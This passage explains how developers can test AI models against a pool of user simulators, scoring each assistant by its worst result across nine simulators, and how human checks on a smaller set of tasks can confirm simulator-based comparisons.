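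Developers can more easily use a pool of simulators as an ambiguity set in testing, by judging each assistant on its worst score instead of its average. In Phan and colleagues' experiment, the lowest score under any of the nine simulators was 27.2 for assistants trained with the team's own simulator and 24.5 for those trained with GPT-5.5. But if all nine are more patient than real customers, even the worst score will be too optimistic. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check that the same assistant still performs better.
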